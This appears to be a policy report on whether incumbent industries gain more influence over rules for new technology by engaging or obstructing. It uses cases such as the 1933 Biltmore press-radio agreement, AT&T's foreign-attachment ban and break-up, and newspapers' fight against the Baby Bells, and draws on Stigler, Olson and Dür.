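# Resisting or shaping the rules for new technology: recorded music, newspapers, taxis, telephone companies, and the lessons for frontier AI

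## What it means to resist or to shape a rule, and how to tell who had influence

New technologies often reach a market before anyone has written rules for them. The firms already in that market can then help write the rules, or they can try to block them, delay them or keep the technology out altogether. Record companies, newspapers, taxi operators and telephone companies all faced this choice between 1933 and 2026, some of them several times. The developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) face it now, as do the industries their models threaten. Which choice gives an industry more say over the final rules?

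In this report, an *incumbent* is an established firm or industry whose position a new technology threatens, and an *entrant* is the firm that brings the technology into the incumbent's market. The *regime* is the set of laws, regulations, court rulings and standard contracts that governs the technology once the main fights are over. *Engagement* means bargaining over the content of a rule or licence while accepting that there will be one. *Obstruction* means trying to prevent, delay or strike down a rule, or to keep the new technology out, whether by lobbying, litigation or refusal to deal. Neither word implies praise or blame, since an industry can engage to win itself a privilege or obstruct a rule that deserves to fail.

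The common view is that industries that fight new technology lose, and recorded music is the usual example. Napster, launched in 1999, let its users copy songs from one another for free. Record companies sued the service, and their American trade association sued thousands of individual file-sharers. Vázquez (2025), in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?*, puts Napster's audience at 80 million before it shut down in 2001 and urges the industry to "avoid resisting innovation while shaping it". In The Economist's *A battle royal is brewing over copyright and AI* (March 2023), a Universal Music executive likewise says it is better to engage with new technologies than to hope they go away, and the columnist adds that the industry took 15 years of falling revenue to learn this. Verity Harding's *Napster's lessons for the AI age* (Bennett Institute for Public Policy, 2024) describes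 a lost decade of lawsuits.

All of this evidence concerns sales, and an industry can lose customers without losing influence over the rules, or the reverse. None of it shows that the record companies lost their say over copyright law. Some of it suggests otherwise, since The Economist also notes that Napster's legal defence failed and copyright law brought the company down.

### Stance and timing

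The common story also fails to separate an incumbent's stance (engagement or obstruction) from its timing (before or after the entrant has a large user base). The lawsuits against file-sharers were both obstructive and late, so we can't tell from their failure to stop file-sharing whether the stance or the timing was at fault. Separating the two gives four combinations.

| | Engagement | Obstruction |
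|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Record companies bargain over the 1998 US digital copyright act, a year before Napster | US railroads fight long-distance trucking with state weight limits, around 1930 |
| **Late** | Record companies accept streaming services such as Spotify, launched in 2008 | Record companies sue Napster and thousands of file-sharers |

Some less famous cases involve industries that acted early. Pamela Samuelson (2025), a copyright scholar, calls the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act a "grand bargain" between the copyright industries and the technology and telephone companies. The copyright industries won broad rules against tampering with copy protection, and in return they accepted safe harbours, which protect firms from liability if they meet stated conditions. The railroads instead resisted a new competitor, as the economist George Stigler showed in *The theory of economic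 regulation* (1971). Trucks carried only about 4 percent of intercity freight by 1930, but the railroads had already noticed them. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one and so did not compete with the trains. German taxi operators also resisted early, by taking Uber to court.

The boundaries are rough. Eighty million users is plainly a large base and 4 percent of freight is not, but many cases fall between. An incumbent can also bargain over one rule while suing over another.

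### Three tests of influence

*Influence* is the difference that an actor's conduct made to the final regime, whether or not the actor prospered. Political scientists use a similar definition: for Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, it is an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Both definitions are causal, which is the source of the trouble, because nobody can observe the regime that would have emerged if the actor had stayed at home. Three tests approach it indirectly:

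- How closely does the final rule match the actor's first stated demand?
- How long did the old rule survive?
- How did the actor fare against similar actors who chose otherwise?

Comparing the outcome with what a group demanded, Dür points out, captures influence through any channel, including private lobbying that leaves no trace. It also stops observers from changing the standard for influence after the fact. He cites a forum of oil companies that kept the EU from creating its own compensation fund for oil spills and steered the matter to international bodies, as it had wanted. The original case study still judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that gets what it sought should count as highly influential.

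An actor's first demand is a better measure of influence than its last, because actors reduce their demands as they learn what they can get. But an opening demand may be a bluff, and a match between demand and outcome can have other causes. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, and finds that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. Governments may anticipate what a big employer would ask for. Counter-lobbying can make the method understate influence, because a group that spends years fending off something worse can achieve a good deal and still end up far from its demand. On balance, Dür expects the method to overstate influence.

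The survival of the old rule, or status quo, is easier to measure but also easier to misread. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues in US politics and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. A Cato Institute review of the book concludes that defenders of the status quo usually have an easy time and often don't need to mobilise. So a rule may survive ten years of attack without its defenders having had any influence. Delay is evidence of influence when the rule outlasts similar rules elsewhere, or when it was clearly about to fall and someone prevented that. Delay benefits those the old rule favours, so taxi operators protected by strict licensing laws gain from every year of it, while newspapers that want a new right to payment gain nothing.

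Comparison with similar actors is the strongest of the three where a good match exists. Dür describes a formal version, paired comparisons, in which the analyst takes every pair of actors and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the final decision, or half a point each for a tie. With *n* actors there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten actors require 45 judgements. The method understates the influence of actors with extreme positions. Suppose a rule would have landed at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, but an industry demanding 100 moves it to 50. A bystander who wanted 50 all along gets a perfect score, while the industry appears to have lost. It therefore helps to compare actors with similar demands who chose different stances or timing, such as American and German taxi operators facing Uber. Even that match is imperfect, because the two countries' laws differed before Uber arrived.

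Dür advises combining methods that err in opposite directions. Tracing the process step by step through documents and interviews tends to miss influence that left no record, so it is a useful check on a method that overestimates influence.

### Winning the rule and losing the market

A rule may fail to protect a company if customers can switch to a substitute that the rule cannot reach. Stigler wrote that in some industries the state cannot efficiently control the substitute, and gave the example of bus lines, which face competition from private car-pooling. A bus company could win every vote in the legislature and still lose its passengers to car-pools.

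He also explained why an industry in that position would keep lobbying. If its assets are durable and specialised, such as railway track or a printing plant, it gains from any measure that slows its contraction, even one that cannot reverse it. By the early 1930s every state regulated the size and weight of trucks, yet the freight that trucking companies hauled grew immensely in the following decades. An industry's decline is therefore weak evidence that its political strategy failed. Its decline should be compared with how fast it would have declined under the rules it was fighting.

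### Why industries often get the rules they want

*Regulatory capture* occurs when rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Stigler's article is the usual reference, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase there. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can do four things for them: pay subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and help to fix prices. Stigler expected an industry to prefer keeping out rivals to receiving cash, because new firms would rush in to share any subsidy. Politicians supply these favours because industries can offer votes and resources in return, while each voter loses too little to make it worth finding out what happened.

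Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits in 1932–33. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits on four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent support, but like other matching tests, the regression shows whose interests the limits fitted without showing what anyone did to obtain them. A further test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results that Stigler called "not robust".

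Later readers have qualified the thesis. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after the article, lists the article's most famous sentence as the leading example of overclaiming. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate version, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, because they absorb the cost of compliance more easily. One of his examples is the US requirement that drug makers prove their products safe and effective. Capture can also happen without corruption. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, observe that it often works through superior expertise, staff who move between industry and government, and control of the agenda.

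Stigler borrowed part of his reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why the small side so often wins. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, starts from the fact that everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a campaign costs $1m and brings an industry $5m. If the industry has two equal firms, each gains $2.5m, and either would pay for the whole campaign alone. With ten equal firms, each gains $0.5m, so none would pay alone, but they can still meet and split the bill. With a million beneficiaries, each gains $5, and no one's contribution makes a visible difference. Olson calls groups of this last kind "latent". His main example is consumers. They share an interest in lower prices, but in every major country most of them don't belong to an organisation that works mainly for that.

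Large groups can organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. Unions that make membership a condition of employment have them, and so do professional associations that offer insurance and referrals. People hoping to enter a closed trade almost never do, which gives an advantage to those already in the trade.

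This logic gives incumbents a reason to move early. Before an entrant has many users, few people outside the incumbent industry stand to lose from a restriction. Once it has millions, the users are still a latent group, but the entrant is a single firm with a strong reason to mobilise them. Capture theory explains contests between an industry and the public better than contests between two concentrated industries. Stigler recognised that an organised opponent makes a favourable rule harder to win and can weaken, delay or prevent it. In AI, the same company can be both an incumbent and an entrant. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that hasty AI laws will entrench incumbents such as Google and Facebook, though these companies are entrants from the standpoint of a newspaper or record label.

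### The trouble with moving early

According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that society can steer a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". The political theorist Langdon Winner similarly argued that year that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technique, and that investment and habit then narrow it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) gives Winner's point as its reason for studying the early "Oversight of AI" hearings that the US Senate held in 2023 and 2024.

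The dilemma, usually discussed as a problem for governments, applies equally to an incumbent deciding what to ask for, since an early bargain can lock in the incumbent's mistakes as well as its gains. The copyright industries bargained in 1998, when little was settled and nobody had seen mass file-sharing. They got strong rules on copy protection, but the bargain also included safe harbours that they came to regret. By Samuelson's account, they expected the courts to narrow these, and their later efforts to revise them have so far failed.

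Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his answer to it. He wanted decisions to be easy to correct and societies to keep several technical options open so that they didn't depend on one. The equivalent for an incumbent would be to ask for a review date or a power to amend the rule, as well as a favourable clause.

### When delay pays

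A simple calculation shows what an incumbent is betting on when it obstructs a rule. Suppose a firm expects to earn $100m a year for 15 years, or $1,500m in all, and a proposed rule would cost it $10m a year. If the firm accepts the rule now, it will earn $90m a year, or $1,350m in all.

Suppose instead that it blocks the rule for five years and then faces one that costs *x* (in $m) a year for the remaining ten. It ends with

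5 × 100 + 10 × (100 − *x*) = 1,500 − 10*x*.

Delay beats acceptance when 1,500 − 10*x* is greater than 1,350, which means when *x* is below 15.

| Annual cost of the later rule | Total if the firm delays | Against accepting now |
|---|---|---|
| $12m | $1,380m | $30m better |
| $15m | $1,350m | equal |
| $30m | $1,200m | $150m worse |

So the firm can accept a later rule that costs up to 50% more and still be better off. At *x* = 12 it has made money despite getting a worse rule, which is another reason to judge a firm's influence separately from its prosperity.

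These figures leave out discounting, which means valuing later money less than earlier money. Discounting favours delay, and at 5 percent a year it raises the break-even point from $15m to about $17m. Legal and lobbying bills work against delay. If the five-year fight costs $20m, the break-even point falls to $13m. More seriously, the figures assume that the firm's income stays at $100m, but it may not, since customers can leave during the fight.

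The choice then depends on *x*, which the firm has to guess. *x* may rise during the five years, as the entrant gains users and lawmakers lose patience with the industry that stalled them. But the entrant may give up or the proposal may die, and then the firm never pays *x*. If the firm thinks there is an even chance of never paying, delay is worthwhile for any *x* below 30.

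## 1933 to 1984: Newspapers restrict radio news, and AT&T restricts rival equipment and carriers

In the early 1930s, radio stations began to report news before newspapers could print it, and they were taking advertisers from the papers during the Depression. Publishers pressed the Associated Press and other wire services, which sell news reports to many outlets, to stop supplying broadcasters. When CBS tried to set up its own news service, the major newspaper chains threatened to stop printing its programme listings. The two sides met at the Biltmore Hotel in New York in December 1933, and the networks conceded almost every point.

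Under the Biltmore agreement, CBS and NBC gave up collecting news. The wire services supplied news to a new Press-Radio Bureau, which offered stations two five-minute bulletins a day. Stations could not air the first before 9.30 a.m. or the second before 9 p.m., so the papers reached their readers first. Each item could run to 30 words at most, and advertisers could not sponsor the bulletins. Commentators had to avoid any news less than 12 hours old. The bureau could send extra flashes only for major breaking stories.

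Independent stations had not signed the Biltmore agreement. In 1934 Herbert Moore, a former United Press reporter who had just left CBS, raised $150,000 and founded the Transradio Press Service, which sold news to stations by teleprinter and shortwave without the Biltmore limits. Losing this market to Transradio, United Press and International News Service, two of the three agencies behind the bureau, began selling news to stations themselves in the spring of 1935. The restrictions had held for little more than a year after the bureau opened in March 1934.

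The publishers got terms very close to their demands but could not hold on to them. A private agreement binds only those who sign it, and each agency stood to gain by breaking it before the other did. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company's (AT&T's) restrictions on rivals were stronger because they had the force of law.

### The ban on foreign attachments

According to a 1995 U.S. Senate report, AT&T was the only provider of long-distance service when Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 to regulate interstate telephone service and radio. AT&T also owned most of the country's local telephone companies and Western Electric, which made their equipment. Together these firms formed the Bell System, which rented telephones to its customers.

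AT&T protected its equipment business through its tariffs. A tariff is a schedule of prices and conditions that a telephone company files with its regulator and that then binds customers much as a law would. AT&T's tariffs forbade customers to attach any "foreign" device, meaning one the telephone company had not supplied, and let the company cut off anyone who did. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) traces the clause to private contracts of 1899 and state tariffs of 1913, so the ban was older than the FCC.

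The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone's mouthpiece and kept people nearby from overhearing a call. Its manufacturer had sold about 125,000 since 1921, and about 40,000 were still in use in 1950, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones. Tran shows that the manufacturer took legal action against AT&T, although many popular accounts say AT&T sued the manufacturer. Bell companies told dealers and customers that the cup violated the tariff, some dealers stopped selling it, and in December 1948 the manufacturer complained to the FCC.

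The FCC held hearings in January 1950 and issued a provisional decision in favour of AT&T a year later. It heard final arguments in November 1951 and then did nothing for four years, during which the ban stayed in force. Its final decision, in December 1955, again favoured AT&T. The commissioners accepted that the cup did not physically harm the network, but they considered it harmful to the public because it muffled the speaker's voice, by up to 13 decibels when the user sealed it against the face.

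In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the FCC's decision. The judges pointed out that a caller could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. Either way, only the two people on the line noticed any difference. The court therefore found that AT&T was interfering with a subscriber's right to use the telephone in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Under this test, a company that wants to ban a device has to point to harm beyond the people who chose to use it. The judges added in a footnote that it seemed unfair for AT&T to be able to sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission.

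The FCC then ordered AT&T to stop banning harmless devices. AT&T filed a new tariff in 1957 and, by Tran's account, conceded as little as it could. The tariff still prohibited any device that connected electrically to the network, and it required proof that any other device was harmless before it could be used.

### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, challenged the new tariff. His Carterfone was a cradle that held a telephone handset and linked the caller to a two-way radio, so that someone in the field could talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. It worked by sound and magnetic induction, with no wire connecting it to the line. Carter sold 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while the telephone companies warned their customers that the device was prohibited. He brought an antitrust suit, and the courts referred the question of the tariff to the FCC.

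AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the quality of the network unless it controlled every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It said that telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved, and that outside manufacturers would have to keep up. The FCC struck out the entire tariff clause because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, and held that it had been unlawful from the start.

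This was awkward for the FCC, which had let the 1957 tariff take effect and had cited the ban for years when people asked about attachments. It answered that it had permitted the tariff but never prescribed it. The ban thus lasted through much of its final decade because the FCC hadn't looked at it closely. In the decision, the FCC also invited the companies to propose new tariffs with their own technical standards for outside equipment.

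### From connecting devices to registration

From January 1969 AT&T let customers attach outside equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a device that the telephone company supplied and placed between the equipment and the line. *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*, in the online History of Computer Communications, describes the version for modems, which send computer data over telephone lines. Only Bell staff could install it, and it cost $2 to $4 a month. It did not allow automatic dialling or answering, although Bell's own modems did both. A manufacturer could sell a modem to a telephone company for direct connection, but a customer who bought the same modem from the manufacturer needed the device.

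AT&T defended this by arguing that a badly maintained modem could send a dangerous voltage down the line. Rivals complained that AT&T was again presuming harm without showing it, which the FCC had condemned in Carterfone. The FCC let the tariffs stand in its *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968). Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented. In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences advised the FCC that the network did need protection, but that enforceable equipment standards would work as well as a physical barrier.

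State regulators then took AT&T's side. They feared that if customers bought their own equipment, the telephone companies would lose rental income and raise local rates. *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, from the History of Computer Communications, recounts that the regulators' association and 17 state commissions studied 1,523 cases of trouble, using data from AT&T, and concluded in 1973 that customers' equipment had harmed service. The FCC analyzed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the companies' own. North Carolina challenged the FCC's authority over equipment used for local calls, and in 1974 the FCC ruled that its policy preempted conflicting state rules.

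In October 1975 the FCC replaced the compulsory device with a registration programme. Once a manufacturer showed that a model met published technical criteria, any customer could plug that model straight into the network. The criteria addressed four harms: danger to telephone workers, damage to company equipment, billing faults, and worse service for people not on the call. The last is close to the test in the Hush-A-Phone ruling. AT&T appealed, and the FCC postponed the start from June 1976 to June 1977.

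In 1977 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against the telephone companies and state commissions in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission*. The companies argued that the FCC had no power over outside manufacturers. The judges replied that the companies were really defending "the carriers' private lawmaking authority" over those manufacturers, which the companies had exercised through their tariffs.

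| Period | Rule | What customers could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1957 | Complete ban | Only the company's own equipment |
| 1957 to 1968 | Ban with a narrow exception | Non-electrical devices proved harmless |
| 1969 to 1977 | Compulsory connecting device | Outside equipment, through the company's device |
| From 1977 | FCC registration | Any registered equipment, directly |

AT&T lost the appeal, but it influenced the content of the programme even while trying to overturn it. The FCC simplified its requirements in response to the companies' suggestions, which saved $250m by the companies' own figures, and it exempted almost all the equipment they already had in service. The first criteria also came largely from the companies' internal standards, which AT&T could have offered in 1968. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) explains that the programme relied on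 these standards because few people outside the industry understood how equipment and network interacted.

### MCI and the long-distance market

The second threat came from Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), a small firm that applied to the FCC in 1963 to build a chain of microwave radio towers between Chicago and St Louis. It planned to sell private lines, which are circuits that a business leases for its own use. AT&T and other established carriers opposed the application, and the FCC took nearly six years to approve it, by four votes to three, in August 1969. In 1971 the FCC opened the private-line market to other new carriers.

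AT&T objected that the newcomers were "skimming the cream". It charged the same price nationwide for calls of equal distance, although calls on busy routes cost much less to carry than calls on quiet ones. Suppose a call costs $1 to carry on a busy route and $3 on a rural one, with equal traffic on both. A uniform price of $2 covers the total cost. If a newcomer charges $1.50 on the busy route and wins all the traffic there, AT&T is left with only the rural calls and loses $1 on each. It must either raise the rural price to $3 or match the newcomer's price and give up uniform pricing.

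The problem was real, although AT&T's pricing policy caused it as much as MCI's entry did. The FCC had expected the new carriers to enlarge the market with novel services, but in the mid-1970s MCI went beyond private lines and began selling Execunet, which customers could use like ordinary long distance. The FCC ordered MCI to stop, but the D.C. Circuit overruled the agency in 1977. AT&T meanwhile restricted the local connections that MCI needed to reach its customers, and MCI sued in 1974.

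### The Bell bill

After losing the FCC's support, AT&T turned to Congress. In November 1975 the telephone industry urged Congress to act promptly in a position paper now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Communications* (1976) folder. The industry argued that firms were already investing in reliance on the FCC's decisions and that the trend would become harder to reverse. On 23 March 1976 Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana introduced the Consumer Communications Reform Act, which critics called the Bell bill. Teno Roncalio of Wyoming sponsored it in the House. AT&T, the independent telephone companies and the telephone workers' unions all supported it. In June AT&T's vice chairman and the lobbyist Charls Walker were due to argue for the bill at a meeting with an aide to President Ford.

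According to briefing cards in the same Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library folder, the bill would declare the interstate network a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A new carrier would have to show that it would not duplicate existing services or raise the cost of telephone service. States would regulate any equipment that customers used for local calls, in practice nearly all of it. AT&T could cut its prices as low as incremental cost, the extra cost of providing one more unit of service, and so undercut its rivals. Tran describes the bill as an attempt to reverse Carterfone and even Hush-A-Phone.

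The industry's main argument was that competition would raise local rates. An average household paid about $9 a month for local service that cost about $17 to provide, $12 for the line and $5 for carrying local calls. Long-distance calls and optional services made up the difference, and competitors were trying to win business in both. Without that revenue, local rates would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cover the cost of service.

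These figures charge the entire $12 to local service, which is disputable because a household also needs its line for long-distance calls. Doing so assumes much of what the industry wanted to prove. Walter Baer and Bridger Mitchell, who studied an independent telephone company in 1975, called the division of such shared costs the chief problem in comparing revenue with cost. The industry also conceded in its paper, which put the increase at more than 70 percent, that the full rise was not expected at any particular time. It would occur only if every contribution from other services disappeared. The Fourth Circuit later noted that states could still subsidise households in other ways, for instance by charging businesses more for their lines.

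Besides Hartke, the bill's Senate backers included the conservative Jesse Helms and the liberal George McGovern, according to *Washington Watch* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, but the bill never came to a vote. Hartke lost his seat that November. Supporters reintroduced the bill in 1977. Lionel Van Deerlin, who chaired the House subcommittee on communications, preferred to rewrite the whole 1934 Act, but his rewrite failed too.

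AT&T's delay in asking for the bill explains its failure better than the loss of a sponsor does, since the bill had wide support in both parties. In 1950 AT&T's opponent had been the maker of a plastic cup. By 1977 IBM, the American Petroleum Institute, the makers of answering machines and business equipment, and the Justice Department, among others, had filed briefs supporting the FCC in the registration case. Paul Baran, an engineer who had advised the FCC, recalled that the arrival of data-communications firms gave the agency "for the first time" a constituency that might find it worthwhile to take on AT&T. As Olson's theory of collective action predicts, a few dozen firms with money at stake organised against the ban, though millions of telephone users never had.

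### The antitrust suit and the break-up

The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric. AT&T settled in 1956, keeping Western Electric but agreeing to license its patents and stay out of markets other than regulated communications. In November 1974 the department sued again, alleging that AT&T had used its control of local telephone lines to shut out competitors in both equipment and long distance. The connecting devices and AT&T's treatment of MCI were central to the case.

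The trial began in 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. When AT&T asked him to dismiss the case that September, he refused and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations of several kinds over a long period. AT&T settled four months later, in January 1982. Greene approved the settlement with changes that August, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets and became seven independent regional companies. It kept long distance, Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs, and it could now sell computers because the 1956 restriction was lifted. Greene barred it from electronic publishing over its own lines for seven years, as newspaper publishers had urged. The regional companies received the local monopolies, the Yellow Pages directories and the Bell name. They had to give every long-distance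 carrier connections equal to AT&T's, and they could not manufacture equipment or offer long distance themselves. The long-distance ban became a main subject of their bargaining over the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

Although AT&T could not get Congress to pass the Bell bill, it could still block legislation it opposed, much as Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying would predict. In March 1982 a House subcommittee unanimously passed a bill that would have added to the terms of the break-up. *The Telecommunications Act of 1982* (1982), a congressional briefing, describes the bill and the dispute over whether the new local companies could survive. AT&T rallied its employees and shareholders against the bill, and the sponsor withdrew it that summer.

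### Did the delay pay?

One argument for AT&T's strategy is how long it worked. The company kept outside equipment off its network almost entirely for two decades after Hush-A-Phone complained, and controlled direct connection for nearly ten more years. Regulators let AT&T earn a set percentage on the capital it had invested, so it earned no return on a telephone or switchboard that a customer bought elsewhere. At 10 percent, for example, $1bn of equipment would earn AT&T $100m a year, or $2bn over 20 years. No bargain on offer in 1948 would have let AT&T keep all of that income.

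The break-up did not wipe out these gains. AT&T's shareholders received stock in all seven regional companies, so they still owned the local monopolies. There is also an argument that the monopoly benefited the public. The Heritage Foundation noted in *Consumer Communications Reform* that 31 percent of American households had a telephone in 1934 and 95 percent had one by the time of the Bell bill debate. Most of that growth happened under the monopoly, although rising incomes must explain part of it.

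The case against AT&T's strategy is much stronger for the years after 1968. Until then the company was defending an existing rule before a friendly regulator, and delay did it little harm. After Carterfone it had an explicit invitation to write the technical standards for outside equipment. Instead it insisted on its own device, which for eight years gave rivals a grievance and the Justice Department evidence. It then had to accept registration anyway, for its own telephones as well as everyone else's. In an interview years later, Baran, who also consulted for AT&T around 1969, drew the lesson, with hindsight, that the company was "probably better off giving in" to the data firms than endangering the rest of its system.

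The delay also hurt callers. Once outside equipment could connect, manufacturers offered answering machines, new kinds of telephone and cheaper modems. *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (Brookings, 2026) credits open access to the telephone network with helping ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, to grow. But ARPANET ran mainly on lines leased from AT&T, so the home modem is a better example of what the attachment rules held back.

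It is harder to tell whether obstruction caused the break-up. The government had already sued to split off Western Electric in 1949, long before Carterfone or MCI, so AT&T might have faced a second suit however it behaved. But the 1949 suit ended in a mild settlement, while the 1974 suit, which came after AT&T had built a record of keeping competitors out, ended with the loss of its local companies.

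General Telephone, the largest of the independent companies, provides a partial comparison. It too barred the Carterfone, and Carter sued it alongside AT&T, but the government never broke it up. General Telephone was much smaller and did not control the national long-distance network, so no rival carrier depended on it to reach most of the country. Obstruction alone did not lead to a break-up, but it was dangerous for AT&T because AT&T owned the local lines that nearly every competitor needed, and each refusal to connect a competitor could become evidence in court.

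## 1982 to 2025: Local telephone companies bargain over a new law, then fight it in court

Newspaper publishers, who had fought radio in 1933, began fighting AT&T in 1980. Pagano's *Electronic Warfare* (1992) traces their alarm to a dinner at a Washington club, where AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, told several publishers that his company considered itself free to offer classified advertisements and an electronic Yellow Pages. The next day Katharine Graham, publisher of the Washington Post and head of the publishers' trade association, hired a former FCC chairman to help lead a campaign against AT&T. AT&T's subsidiary in Texas also asked the state to approve a test of a computerised directory, which would carry news headlines, weather and sports as well as telephone numbers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T and the control of news*.

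The publishers argued that whoever owns the wires should not also supply the information that travels over them, because the owner could favour its own services and give rivals worse connections. They called this the diversity principle. It was a reasonable worry about a monopoly, but it also served the publishers' interests. The columnist Michael Kinsley pointed out that only 34 of the 1,560 American cities with newspapers had real newspaper competition, and he thought publishers mainly feared for their hold on local advertising. According to Pagano, advertising brought in about 80 percent of a newspaper's revenue.

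The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), the decree that broke up AT&T, gave the publishers most of what they wanted. It barred AT&T from electronic publishing for seven years and barred the new regional companies, known as the Baby Bells or the Bells, from all "information services" indefinitely. To be released from the second ban, a Bell had to show that there was no substantial possibility that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition in the new market.

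### The ban ends and the publishers go to Congress

In 1987 the Justice Department supported lifting the limits on the Bells. Judge Greene, who still supervised the decree, let them transmit information that other companies produced but not produce their own. An appeals court then instructed him to lift the rest of the ban unless he had concrete evidence that the Bells would harm competition. He had none, so he lifted it in July 1991, while predicting that a few conglomerates would come to control the country's sources of information. He delayed the change by a year. The appeals court struck down the delay on 7 October, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Baby Bells Acquire New Rights* reported.

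After nine years of defending an existing rule, the publishers now needed a new one, which is much harder to get. Jim Cooper, a Democrat from Tennessee, introduced their bill the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The bill would have kept each Bell out of electronic publishing in its own region until half of its customers had access to a rival local network and a tenth had signed up to one.

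Callahan (1995), in *The Newspaper Lobby*, found that the publishers' association spent less than $40,000 on federal lobbying in 1988 and a record $1.2m in 1992. The association, cable companies and consumer groups ran advertisements with the slogan "Don't Baby the Bells". MCI also joined the coalition. Taylor, in *Fight For The Future*, explains that long-distance carriers had a stake because the Bells were pressing to enter their market too. An executive at one of the Bells replied, in the Los Angeles Times (1991), that newspapers had already had ten years of protection and apparently wanted ten more.

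Few members of Congress wanted to choose between their telephone company and their local newspaper. Cooper complained to Pagano that the newspapers could not agree among themselves, since the editors' society had not backed his bill and some reporters enjoyed provoking their publishers. Each attempt at legislation proposed weaker limits than the last.

| Date | Rule or proposal | Limit on the Bells' electronic publishing |
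|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Break-up decree | Banned, with no end date |
| 1991 | Cooper's bill (not passed) | Banned until local competition reached a set level |
| 1992 | U.S. Congress' *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (not passed) | A seven-year wait |
| 1996 | Telecommunications Act, section 274 | Allowed through a separate company, with limits for four years |

The publishers won some restrictions on the Bells in February 1996, three months after Callahan had concluded that they had failed to. The restrictions were in section 274 of the U.S. Congress' *Telecommunications Act of 1996*. A Bell could publish over its own telephone service only through a separate company or a joint venture. The separate company had to keep its own accounts and could not share officers, property or a brand name with the Bell, and the Bell could not advertise it. A Bell could normally own no more than half of a joint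 venture, but the FCC could raise this to 80 percent if the partner was a small local publisher. All of these limits expired in February 2000. BellSouth, one of the seven Bells, challenged the section as an unconstitutional punishment of named companies and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 1998.

### What the publishers gained

The publishers did well, judged by how long the old rule survived. Although the Bells were among the largest companies in the country, the 1982 ban kept them from publishing their own information for more than seven years after the break-up. From October 1991, they could publish without limits for more than four years, before section 274 imposed restrictions that were milder than the ban and lasted until 2000.

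The publishers did little with the time. In 1983 Knight-Ridder, a newspaper chain, launched Viewtron, which sent news, shopping and messages to home terminals. Subscribers spent most of their time on messages, bulletin boards and study guides, but the company put about 80 percent of the budget into news, which brought in less than 20 percent of the revenue. It closed the service in 1986. The next year Robert Johnson, the publisher of Newsday, warned his colleagues that they must invest in electronic services or lose the argument for protection. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Knight-Ridder's laboratory for the newspaper of the future then had a staff of seven, and that companies across the industry were only beginning to act.

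Section 274 did not cover the companies that made the best use of the web. Its limits applied to the Bells and to publishing over the Bells' own telephone service. Craigslist and eBay, which both began in 1995, owned no telephone lines, and neither did the new job sites. The publishers had been right to fear losing classified advertising, which was the first part of their business to shrink. By their association's figures, it fell from $19.6bn in 2000 to less than $5bn in 2012. But they had spent 15 years guarding against the wrong competitor. The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1994) reported that AT&T, the company that had first alarmed the publishers, bought the online service that was about to carry the Washington Post.

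Viewtron's experience suggests that few households in the 1980s wanted such a service from any company, though the ban may still have kept the Bells from taking the classified market ten years earlier.

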